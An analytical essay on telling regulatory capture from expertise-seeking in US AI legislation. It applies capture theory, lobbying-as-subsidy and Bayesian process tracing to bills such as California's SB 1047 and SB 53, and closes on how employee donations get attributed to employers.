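# Telling industry capture from expertise-seeking in AI legislation: what each kind of evidence can show

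## What capture means, and why consulting industry is not enough to show it

Regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science, means that an industry has shaped the rules that govern it to benefit itself at the public's expense. In AI policy, nearly every side now accuses the others of it. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Colorado and the US Congress have drafted a series of AI bills. Several target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies stand to gain or lose from the bills, but legislators consult them because they know things about their models that are hard to find out elsewhere. People who suspect that this consultation has become capture usually point to public records: campaign donations, lobbying reports, consultation responses, bill text that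 matches a lobbyist's draft, amendments and votes. What such records can prove depends on how "capture" is defined, and most people who use the word never define it.

### A request and an amendment

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that this would make developers answerable for uses they could not control and discourage them from releasing models openly. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a copy. The committee then handling the bill amended the clause to exempt copies outside the developer's control and to let a company build the shutdown switch into its hardware instead of the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's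 *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, presents the Chamber's complaint directly above the change.

The committee may have learned that it was asking for something nobody could do, or an opponent of the bill may have used a technical complaint to free companies from responsibility for the models they release. The wording, dates and order of events are consistent with both explanations.

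Another objection from the Chamber, which opposed the bill, helped to make it stricter. The bill let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption, so every developer of a covered model faced the full set of duties.

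### From Stigler's theory to a three-part standard

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping competitors out. A small group of firms with a great deal at stake will organise and pay for a favourable rule, while the millions of consumers who each lose a little will mostly not notice. His standard examples were state limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations. Legislatures made most of these rules, so the theory applies to bills as well as agencies.

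Stigler also proposed detecting capture by looking at who gained from a rule and inferring that its real purpose was to benefit them. Much later work did the same. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticize this habit. Citing the economist Roger Noll, they argue that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. One of their examples is workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that the large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had met them, and he took this as a sign that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also last because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

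Under their own, stricter definition, regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs law or its application away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. An argument that capture has occurred should therefore have three components.

1. A model of the public interest that someone could contest and show to be mistaken.
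2. A shift in policy away from that benchmark and toward the industry.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Public accusations of capture most often skip the first component, a measure of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss ask only that the accuser state a measure and defend it, and they do not choose between democratic majorities and welfare economics. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025 on how to regulate frontier models. The legislature then wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The report is a usable measure because it is public, it predates the final bill, and both the bill's supporters and its opponents quote it, though anyone is free to argue that the working group was wrong.

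Neither motive nor benefit is enough to satisfy the third component. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that they had. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error. They say the American case that perhaps comes closest to meeting the standard is the old federal board that controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they find the third component hard to prove.

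The words "consistently or repeatedly" are hard to apply to a single bill. A fair reading is that the pattern may run across the many decisions that make up a bill's passage, or across several bills, but that a single concession is not enough, however suspicious it looks.

### Degrees of capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced a regulation's public benefit but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement.

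SB 53 may be an example of weak capture. An earlier version required independent audits of developers from 2030. The legislature dropped this requirement, along with much else, to address "opposition concerns", according to the bill's staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The working group had stressed independent evaluation, so by that benchmark the bill moved away from the public interest. The remaining provisions still require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Dropping the audits was a step toward weak capture if industry pressure caused it and the audits would have been worth their cost, but neither condition is obvious.

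Strong capture is clearer in an invented case. Suppose a state required a licence to train any large model, and the leading companies had shaped the test so that only they could pass it, with no gain in safety. Repealing that law would serve the public better than keeping it. Or suppose Congress, at the industry's urging, overrode every state safety law and put nothing in its place. That would also be strong capture, but repeal would be an odd remedy because the law's fault is that it removes protection. Carpenter and Moss recommend replacement in such cases.

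The distinction matters when people decide how to act on an accusation of capture. Someone who shows that lobbyists weakened a safety bill has not shown that the state would be better off without the bill.

### Why legislators have to ask

Lawmakers ordinarily need advice. Expertise-seeking, as opposed to capture, means consulting interested parties for knowledge that lawmakers lack, while judging the advice by the bill's public purpose.

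The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 shows how much technical information legislators lack. The committee had to consider when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on new data) should take over legal responsibility for it. The bill set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 that brought a new model under the law. To check whether this made sense, committee staff used leaked specifications of OpenAI's GPT-4, posted on Twitter, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). They compared that with OpenAI's public advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is roughly one 65-millionth of the leaked figure, so fine-tuning might make a model dangerous long before it reached the bill's threshold. The staff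 warned that the leak might not be reliable, a doubt that OpenAI could easily have resolved.

California's working group said that frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and what risks they carry. It drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. Developers' knowledge makes them worth consulting, but it also makes their advice hard for others to check. Universities are poorly placed to fill the gap because they lack the computing power to study models at frontier scale.

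*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) addresses a pattern that had long puzzled political scientists. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, only occasionally approach the undecided, and avoid their opponents. This would waste money if they were trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists are usually giving their allies a "legislative subsidy" of scarce resources, namely policy information, political intelligence and labour, to help them pursue aims they already hold.

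The reasoning rests on three assumptions: influencing a bill takes work, a legislator's office has little time and few staff, and the legislator cares about several issues, some more than others. In a simple model, a legislator spends *h* hours on an AI bill and makes *h* units of progress. A lobbyist who supplies draft clauses, briefings and a count of likely votes raises this to (1 + *s*)*h*, where *s* measures the help. The help works like a matching grant. It achieves nothing if *h* is zero, so there is no point in offering it to an opponent. If *s* is 1, work that took fifty hours now takes twenty-five, and the legislator can spend the other twenty-five pushing the AI bill further. The legislator's opinions have not changed; in economists' terms, lobbying has shifted the budget line but not the utility function.

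The model also explains, as vote-buying does not, why legislators give so much access to think tanks and public-interest groups that have no campaign money to offer. In California an organisation that formally backs a bill is its "sponsor", and one of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Its help to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, fits the description of a subsidy as well as any trade association's help to the bill's critics does.

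This does not rule out capture. If one side can afford far more subsidy than the other, its allies will get more done, and policy will drift its way without anyone changing their mind or doing a favour. Whether that drift counts as capture again depends on the benchmark. But under this model, a legislator who works closely with a company's lobbyists and uses their drafts may be doing exactly what the legislator would have wanted to do with a bigger staff, so capture can't be inferred from close cooperation alone, as it often is.

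### Two directions, and who has alleged each

Stigler and his contemporaries worried about companies that seek regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms make rules weaker or cheaper to obey than would best serve the public interest. Most complaints in recent decades have been about corrosive capture. One of its tools has been preemption, the use of a federal law or rule to displace state laws on the same subject. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

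An AI bill could go wrong in either direction. People inside the industry raised the suspicion of corrosion early. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly committee opened its SB 1047 analysis with the passage. It comes from people in a position to know, but it establishes only a motive.

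The opposite suspicion predates all of these bills. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to try to achieve regulatory capture of the AI industry. The charge that drew the most notice came in October 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups are among the company's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

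The text of SB 53 mostly supports Amodei. The main duties fall on developers above that revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish a short report, report serious incidents, and respect whistleblower protections. The lobbying positions also count against the charge. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reprinted, Anthropic approved of the exemptions for smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, all critics of the bill, objected to the revenue test and argued that small developers of dangerous models should be covered.

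But Anthropic's letter also said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already do and create a level playing field, which could support Sacks's case. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would ask for a rule that costs it nothing, because it already complies, but costs its less careful competitors something. A firm would also ask for such a rule if it feared that competition would push everyone, itself included, to cut corners on safety, which is the reason Anthropic gave. The rivals here are large companies, so harming startups is an unlikely motive, but Anthropic may still have wanted to raise those rivals' costs.

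The economist Bruce Yandle named this sort of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day, and they quietly profited while the Baptists made the public argument. SB 53's supporters, who included Anthropic, labour unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups, fit this pattern. Coalitions on the other side can fit it too, when large companies back the cause of startups and open-source programmers. But the pattern shows little by itself. The Baptists were sincere and might have won without the bootleggers, so finding that a law's supporters include a company that stands to profit doesn't show that the company changed the law.

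A third accusation concerns donors. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose funders worry about catastrophic AI risk, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation is not a regulated industry, but Carpenter and Moss allow that activists, too, may value a good such as safety more highly than the public does and may distort regulation to match. The accusation has to meet the same three-part standard. The defence is again that offices short of technical staff need the help.

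Anyone testing one of these claims has to fix its direction before looking at the evidence, because otherwise nothing could count against it. A safety bill that gets weaker would be called corrosion if a company had opposed it, and a bill that passes would be called a barrier to entry if the company had supported it, which repeats Noll's tautology. A testable claim names the interested party, the clause, the direction in which the party wanted to move it, and the benchmark that makes the move a bad one. "Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture" would be hard to refute from the record, but "Anthropic sought duties that smaller rivals could not afford" can be tested, and the revenue exemption in SB 53 counts against it.

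### The bills

Five legislative fights supply most of the evidence on AI. The entries below give their state in early December 2026.

| Measure | Purpose | Status | Main supporters | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocols, audits, shutdown capability and penalties for developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, OpenAI, Meta |
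| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it in September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; the California Chamber and TechNet unless amended |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and fast incident reports from frontier developers | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes; takes effect January 2027 | Its author Alex Bores; the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Technology trade groups, investors at Andreessen Horowitz |
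| Colorado AI Act | Duties to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and the like | The legislature replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, whose duties start in January 2027 | Senator Robert Rodriguez, consumer and labour groups | Business and technology groups; x.AI, which sued |
| Federal preemption | One national rule in place of state AI laws | An executive order of December 2025; the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | President Trump; Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | State legislators of both parties, privacy and safety groups |

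Newsom wrote in his veto message for SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Trade associations had made the same argument against the bill. Newsom may have taken it from them, found it convincing, or both.

New York's act closely resembles SB 53, but the version the legislature passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the New York act as enacted, with a date of 1 January 2027.

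Unlike the others, Colorado's law regulated the use of AI in decisions about individuals, whoever built the model. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the repeal to mounting concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan legislative committee whose report recommended the new text. There was also pressure from the courts, since a federal judge had blocked enforcement of the old law on 27 April, two months before it was due to start (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive", a remark a legislator might make after either being captured or learning something.

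The federal fight has split people along unusual lines. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026), and 203 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The sponsors took comments for seven weeks. The FRONTIER Act that followed had narrower preemption and included audits by independent third parties. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according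 to a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

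All these bills follow much the same route. A member introduces the text, a committee hears from interested parties and amends it, and the full chamber debates, amends and votes on it. The second chamber does the same, the two agree on one version, and the governor or president signs or vetoes it. Colorado's replacement law went through these stages in two weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate on 1 May. Two Senate committees and the Senate floor amended it on 5 and 6 May, a House committee amended it on 8 May, the Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The official page lists six amendments and the stage at which each passed, but not who asked for them. Much of the bargaining also took place before 1 May, when there was not yet a bill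 to amend.

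## How to weigh a piece of evidence

Industry capture and expertise-seeking predict nearly the same observations across most of the public record, as they did with the shutdown clause in SB 1047.

### Why industry often gets what it wants

Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of scholars have repeatedly shown that laws and agency decisions line up with the wishes of the regulated industry, but few have shown that capture is the reason. Legislators may be representing their voters, as when a member whose district depends on a chip factory votes the way the factory's owner would like. The public and the industry may also want the same thing. For example, both would prefer that a published AI incident report leave out details an attacker could reuse.

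Carpenter's other alternative is that officials have sound reasons to treat some firms differently. A legislature might ask less of a company whose models outsiders have tested for years than of an unknown one, and this would look like a favour to incumbents. Carpenter and Moss cite Carpenter's 2004 mathematical model, in which a drug regulator that learns over time ends up protecting some producers even though none has captured it.

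Noll criticized the circular reasoning of inferring capture from who gained, which ignores all of these possibilities. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and industries in the American South more heavily. They called this "predation by regulation" and rejected the idea that the uneven burden was an innocent by-product, partly because Congress had shown no interest in correcting it. But almost any rule with fixed paperwork costs, such as a law requiring every AI developer to publish a safety plan, will fall harder on small firms, whoever wrote it.

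Donors, like lobbyists, often pick legislators who already agree with them, which produces a correlation between donations and votes known as a selection effect. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 40 oppose an AI safety bill and 60 support it, and all of them will vote that way regardless of donations. An AI company donates to 30 of the opponents and, to stay on good terms, to five of the supporters. Of the 35 members with company money, 30 vote no (86%). Of the 65 without it, 10 vote no (15%). The donations changed no votes despite this large gap. Researchers who compare donations with recorded votes have spent decades trying to remove this effect from their data.

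A bill can also influence what companies do. A company that reads a draft and expects it to pass may decide to endorse it, and its letter of support will then match the law because the company followed the legislature. This may partly explain Anthropic's support for SB 53. Bills that threaten companies also attract the most lobbying, so someone who compared many bills might find that heavy lobbying goes with strict laws and wrongly conclude that lobbying is harmless.

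All of this matters more because no one can observe what the legislators would have done had the company stayed silent. The law professor Cary Coglianese points out in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that we can observe lobbying but not its influence. Even whether industry benefited depends on the comparison. He imagines an industry that persuades its regulator to replace a proposed rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet, but worse off than with no rule. A bad rule may also result from laziness, shortsightedness or incompetence rather than capture.

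The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 raises the same problem. After SB 1047 was vetoed, SB 53's author may have removed the requirement to avoid a second veto, and might have done so even without any lobbying.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Carpenter complained in an essay for ProMarket that society has never settled on the "red flags" that identify capture. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, offers a way to decide whether something deserves to be one. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

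*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if capture occurred, divided by its probability if capture did not occur. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's mind about whether capture occurred.

In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company captured a committee's decision on a clause, and for simplicity treats expertise-seeking as the only alternative. The odds of capture are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The observer then learns that the committee adopted the company's clause. The probability of this was 0.9 if the company had captured the decision, and still 0.6 if the committee was looking for expertise, because companies often ask for sensible things. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives about 0.64,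 which is a probability of about 39%.

Now suppose the observer starts again from 30% and learns that a university laboratory with no stake in the bill had advised the committee in writing to reject the clause. The committee adopted it anyway and gave no public reason. Honest legislators sometimes overrule an adviser, but they can usually explain why, so this evidence might have a probability of 0.5 under capture and only 0.1 under expertise-seeking. The ratio is 5, so the odds of capture rise to about 2.14, which is a probability of about 68%.

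The second finding is less likely than the first whether legislators were captured or seeking expertise, but it is much stronger evidence. Someone looking for capture should therefore shift their effort from collecting examples of what captured legislators usually do to looking for things honest legislators rarely do.

Accusations of capture do poorly by this measure. Yackee's *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) found that interest groups in US Food and Drug Administration rulemaking tended to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way. If losers will allege capture whether or not it happened, their allegations are weak evidence that it did. This applies as much to a safety group that lost a clause as to a startup that lost an exemption.

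The starting figure of 30% is also only an assumption. Engstrom (2013) wrote in *Corralling Capture* that even a hard look at the political science finds little solid evidence that the classic, material kind of capture exists, and that concentrated interests often lose, "sometimes spectacularly". This is a good reason not to start near certainty but a weaker reason to start near zero, because the lack of comparisons makes capture hard to rule out as well as hard to prove.

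### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios would count the adoption twice, because the second finding, that the committee adopted the clause against advice, already includes the first, that it adopted the clause. The product, 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, would raise the probability from 30% to about 76%, which is too high.

The correct method is to work out how likely the second fact is under each hypothesis, given the first. If the committee adopted the clause, the chance that it did so against advice and without explanation is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, under capture and 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, under expertise-seeking. The ratio of these chances is 3.33. Multiplying it by the first fact's ratio of 1.5 gives 5, as before, so the probability of capture is still 68%.

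It is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the probability of capture starts at 30%, and five newspapers report one leaked memo whose likelihood ratio is 1.5. The memo raises the probability to 39%, but someone who treated the articles as five separate findings would apply the ratio five times and arrive at 76%. Real cases rarely overlap so neatly, but the same mistake can occur. A company that cares about a bill will tend to donate, hire lobbyists, submit comments and brief reporters all at once. Each activity leaves its own public record, but ten such records may be only slightly stronger evidence of capture than one, because they may all follow from the bill mattering to the company, which would be true whether or not it captured anyone.

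### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to work out what caused a single event, such as the passage of one amendment. They assess evidence with four tests, which TASO's *Process tracing briefing* credits to a 1997 work by Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that favors one explanation without settling the question. A lobbyist's meeting with a bill's author in the week before an amendment is an example, because both captured and conscientious authors take such meetings.

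A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain a serious candidate, as Andrew Bennett explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014). If a company caused an amendment, it must have wanted the change and said so before the bill's author agreed to it. The California Chamber of Commerce's objection to the shutdown clause in SB 1047 passes this test. The charge that Anthropic used SB 53 to burden startups does poorly on its own hoop test because of the law's revenue exemption.

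A *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, though according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, it does not definitively rule out the others. An example would be an email in which a legislator's aide admits that a clause won't benefit the public but says it has to go in because the company is threatening to fund an opponent. Failing to find such an email weakens the case for capture but does not rule it out.

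A *doubly decisive* test would settle the question either way. Suppose a court ordered an office to release every draft, memo and message about an amendment. If these records showed that the staff had agreed with independent advisers who opposed the amendment, but had given way after a threat and only because of it, few people would doubt that this was capture. If they showed instead that independent engineers had recommended the amendment and the staff had checked their reasoning, few would still believe it was capture. BetterEvaluation notes that evidence this good is rarely available.

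The tests correspond to different likelihood ratios. The table gives invented probabilities for the four examples, again with a starting probability of 30%.

| Test | What an investigator looks for | Chance of finding it under capture | Chance under expertise-seeking | Probability of capture if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A meeting shortly before the amendment | 0.60 | 0.50 | 34% | 26% |
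| Hoop | A company request that came before the change | 0.98 | 0.60 | 41% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | An aide's email about a threat | 0.15 | 0.005 | 93% | 27% |
| Doubly decisive | A full file showing that staff gave way to a threat | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

The hoop test is the most likely to mislead. Journalists and campaigners often find that a company requested a change before it was made. This can look damning, but in this example it raises the probability only from 30% to 41%. The test is mainly useful when an accusation fails it. If careful searching shows that the company never wanted the change, the accusation is almost certainly wrong.

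A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the search would probably have found it if it did. TASO repeats an example from Bennett and his co-author Jeffrey Checkel, in which feeling in a pocket and finding no change is strong evidence that the pocket holds none. Finding no private threat in published records is much weaker evidence, because the threat would probably not be there even if someone had made it. The figure of 0.15 in the table has to cover both the chance that an aide wrote such an email and the chance that it became public. Doubts about authenticity also weaken a test, so a leaked email that might be a forgery is only a straw in the wind until someone verifies it.

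The tests, like the arithmetic, also assume that the explanations compete. They may not, as David Collier accepted in a 2019 addendum to his widely used 2011 guide to the method. He drew on work by Sherry Zaks, who pointed out that two explanations can both be true, or one can include the other. A committee may consult a company because it needs to know how models work, learn a good deal, and still let the company move a clause away from the public interest. In such a case, proof of honest consultation doesn't rule out capture. A better pair of hypotheses is that the company did or did not move the clause away from the public interest, since real consultation is possible under both.

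### The objection that the numbers are made up

Nobody has a sample of committees known to be captured and another of committees known to be honest, so nobody can count how often each kind adopts industry clauses. Analysts therefore have to estimate the probabilities by judgement, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it.

The usual reply is that anyone who calls a piece of evidence strong or weak has already made the same judgement without writing it down. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) puts this into practice by reworking the appendix to Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit Bayesian reasoning. Critics can dispute an explicit number. For example, a reader who thinks that honest committees often ignore outside advice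 can say that 0.1 should be 0.25, which cuts the ratio from 5 to 2 and the result from 68% to 46%.

Trying a range of numbers also shows which conclusions depend on the numbers chosen. If the ratio for an adopted clause is anywhere between 1.1 and 2, an observer who starts with a 30% probability of capture ends between 32% and 46%, so adoption alone does not make capture more likely than not at any reasonable ratio. Some of the numbers could be estimated by counting. For example, a researcher could estimate how often committees accept good technical suggestions by counting how often they accept them from universities and small charities, which have no money to offer.

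Two people who start with a 10% and a 60% probability of capture, and agree that a finding has a likelihood ratio of 5, will still end up at 36% and 88%. If they disagree about whether the finding favours capture at all, the arithmetic cannot resolve it. Bennett, writing later about the evaluation of public programmes, judged that explicit Bayesian process tracing "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving causal inference. For AI bills, its main use is to make accusers say how likely the evidence would be if the legislators were honest, which most of them fail to do.

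### Two studies of capture in AI policy

The two main studies of capture in AI policy focus on mechanisms, the routes by which companies might influence policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who worked on AI policy, mostly in the United States. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then presented a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most at the time.

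Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss) came up in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13. Industry influence over academic research came up in 10, and information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively) in nine. Only four experts described donations and gifts as currently important.

Most interviewees worried that industry would weaken or prevent regulation, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three, an economist, thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to do the same. Anthropic's support for SB 53 later aroused the same suspicion.

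Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. They also found that it would be hard to agree on a benchmark. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

The interviews are good evidence that informed people saw companies trying to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that the companies succeeded, because Wei and colleagues did not compare what policymakers did with what they would have done without the companies' efforts. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This avoided self-serving denials but also excluded the people who know most about what the companies intended. The interviews took place before any of the bills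 described above reached a floor vote, so they cannot show what happened to a particular clause.

Some of the testimony fits both capture and expertise-seeking. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing where former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. The staffer said they gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. The staffer also said that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind, which is another example of a selection effect.

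For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, from earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil and from reports on AI. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

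That result depends heavily on what counts as an instance. The list of mechanisms includes lobbying, defined as communication intended to influence an official, so any report of lobbying adds to the total whether or not the lobbying worked. Two of the most frequent mechanisms are disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them. A company that ignores copyright law has not shaped the law by doing so, so this is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Another mechanism, government adopting the industry's framing, could describe either an official captured by a lobbyist or one who heard the arguments and found them convincing.

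The readers also found the mechanisms hard to identify. Before discussion, the two readers of an article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases, some of the same mechanisms in 44 and none of the same in 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but it cannot show that a different team would have chosen the same labels.

The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum and in 3% of the Reuters stories. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it oversees, the figures were 24% and 5%. Forum members had chosen their articles because the articles concerned regulation and capture, so a high count was almost certain. The Reuters figures also depend on what reporters found newsworthy. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters story rose from about two in the first two periods to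 about three in early 2025, perhaps because companies were doing more, journalists were reporting more of it, or both. Birhane and colleagues warn that changes in Reuters' reporting may have affected their findings.

They also state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. The 249 instances are therefore press reports of conduct that the team associates with capture. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, is less careful. It says the research suggests Big AI "has undermined and resisted regulation". Press reports can document resistance, but showing that the companies undermined a rule would require knowing what the rule would have been without them.

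## Whose money it is: donations attributed to an employer

Each campaign donation comes with a name, a date and an amount, but the name is usually a person's, not a company's. When a news story reports that an AI company gave money to a legislator, the company may have given all, some or none of it. Such donations can therefore be weaker evidence of the company's influence than they look.

### From the donor's form to the headline

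Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives $3,500 to a candidate for Congress. Federal law requires campaigns to try to collect the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, so the donation page asks for these and the engineer types them in. If the engineer leaves the employer blank, the campaign has to ask once more within 30 days. If the engineer still doesn't answer, the campaign has made the "best efforts" the law requires, according to *Best efforts to document receipts*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the records. The campaign doesn't have to check an answer with the employer.

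A journalist or a tracking website then searches the published records for every donor who named the company, and adds up the gifts. These employer-attributed donations are personal contributions counted under a company's name. Careful reporters make clear that employees gave the money, as Beale did in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (2026), though the story's first sentence adds that lawmakers were weighing AI safety rules at the time, which encourages readers to connect the two. Less careful writers leave out the employees and report that the company gave the money.

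A claim that a company gave its own money to a federal candidate describes an illegal gift. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* explains that corporations may not make such gifts directly or by repaying employees through bonuses. A company can set up a PAC and pay its running costs, and the PAC can give limited sums to candidates from money it has raised from individuals. The company can also give its own money to super PACs, which do not give to candidates (FEC guidance for political committees covers both kinds of PAC).

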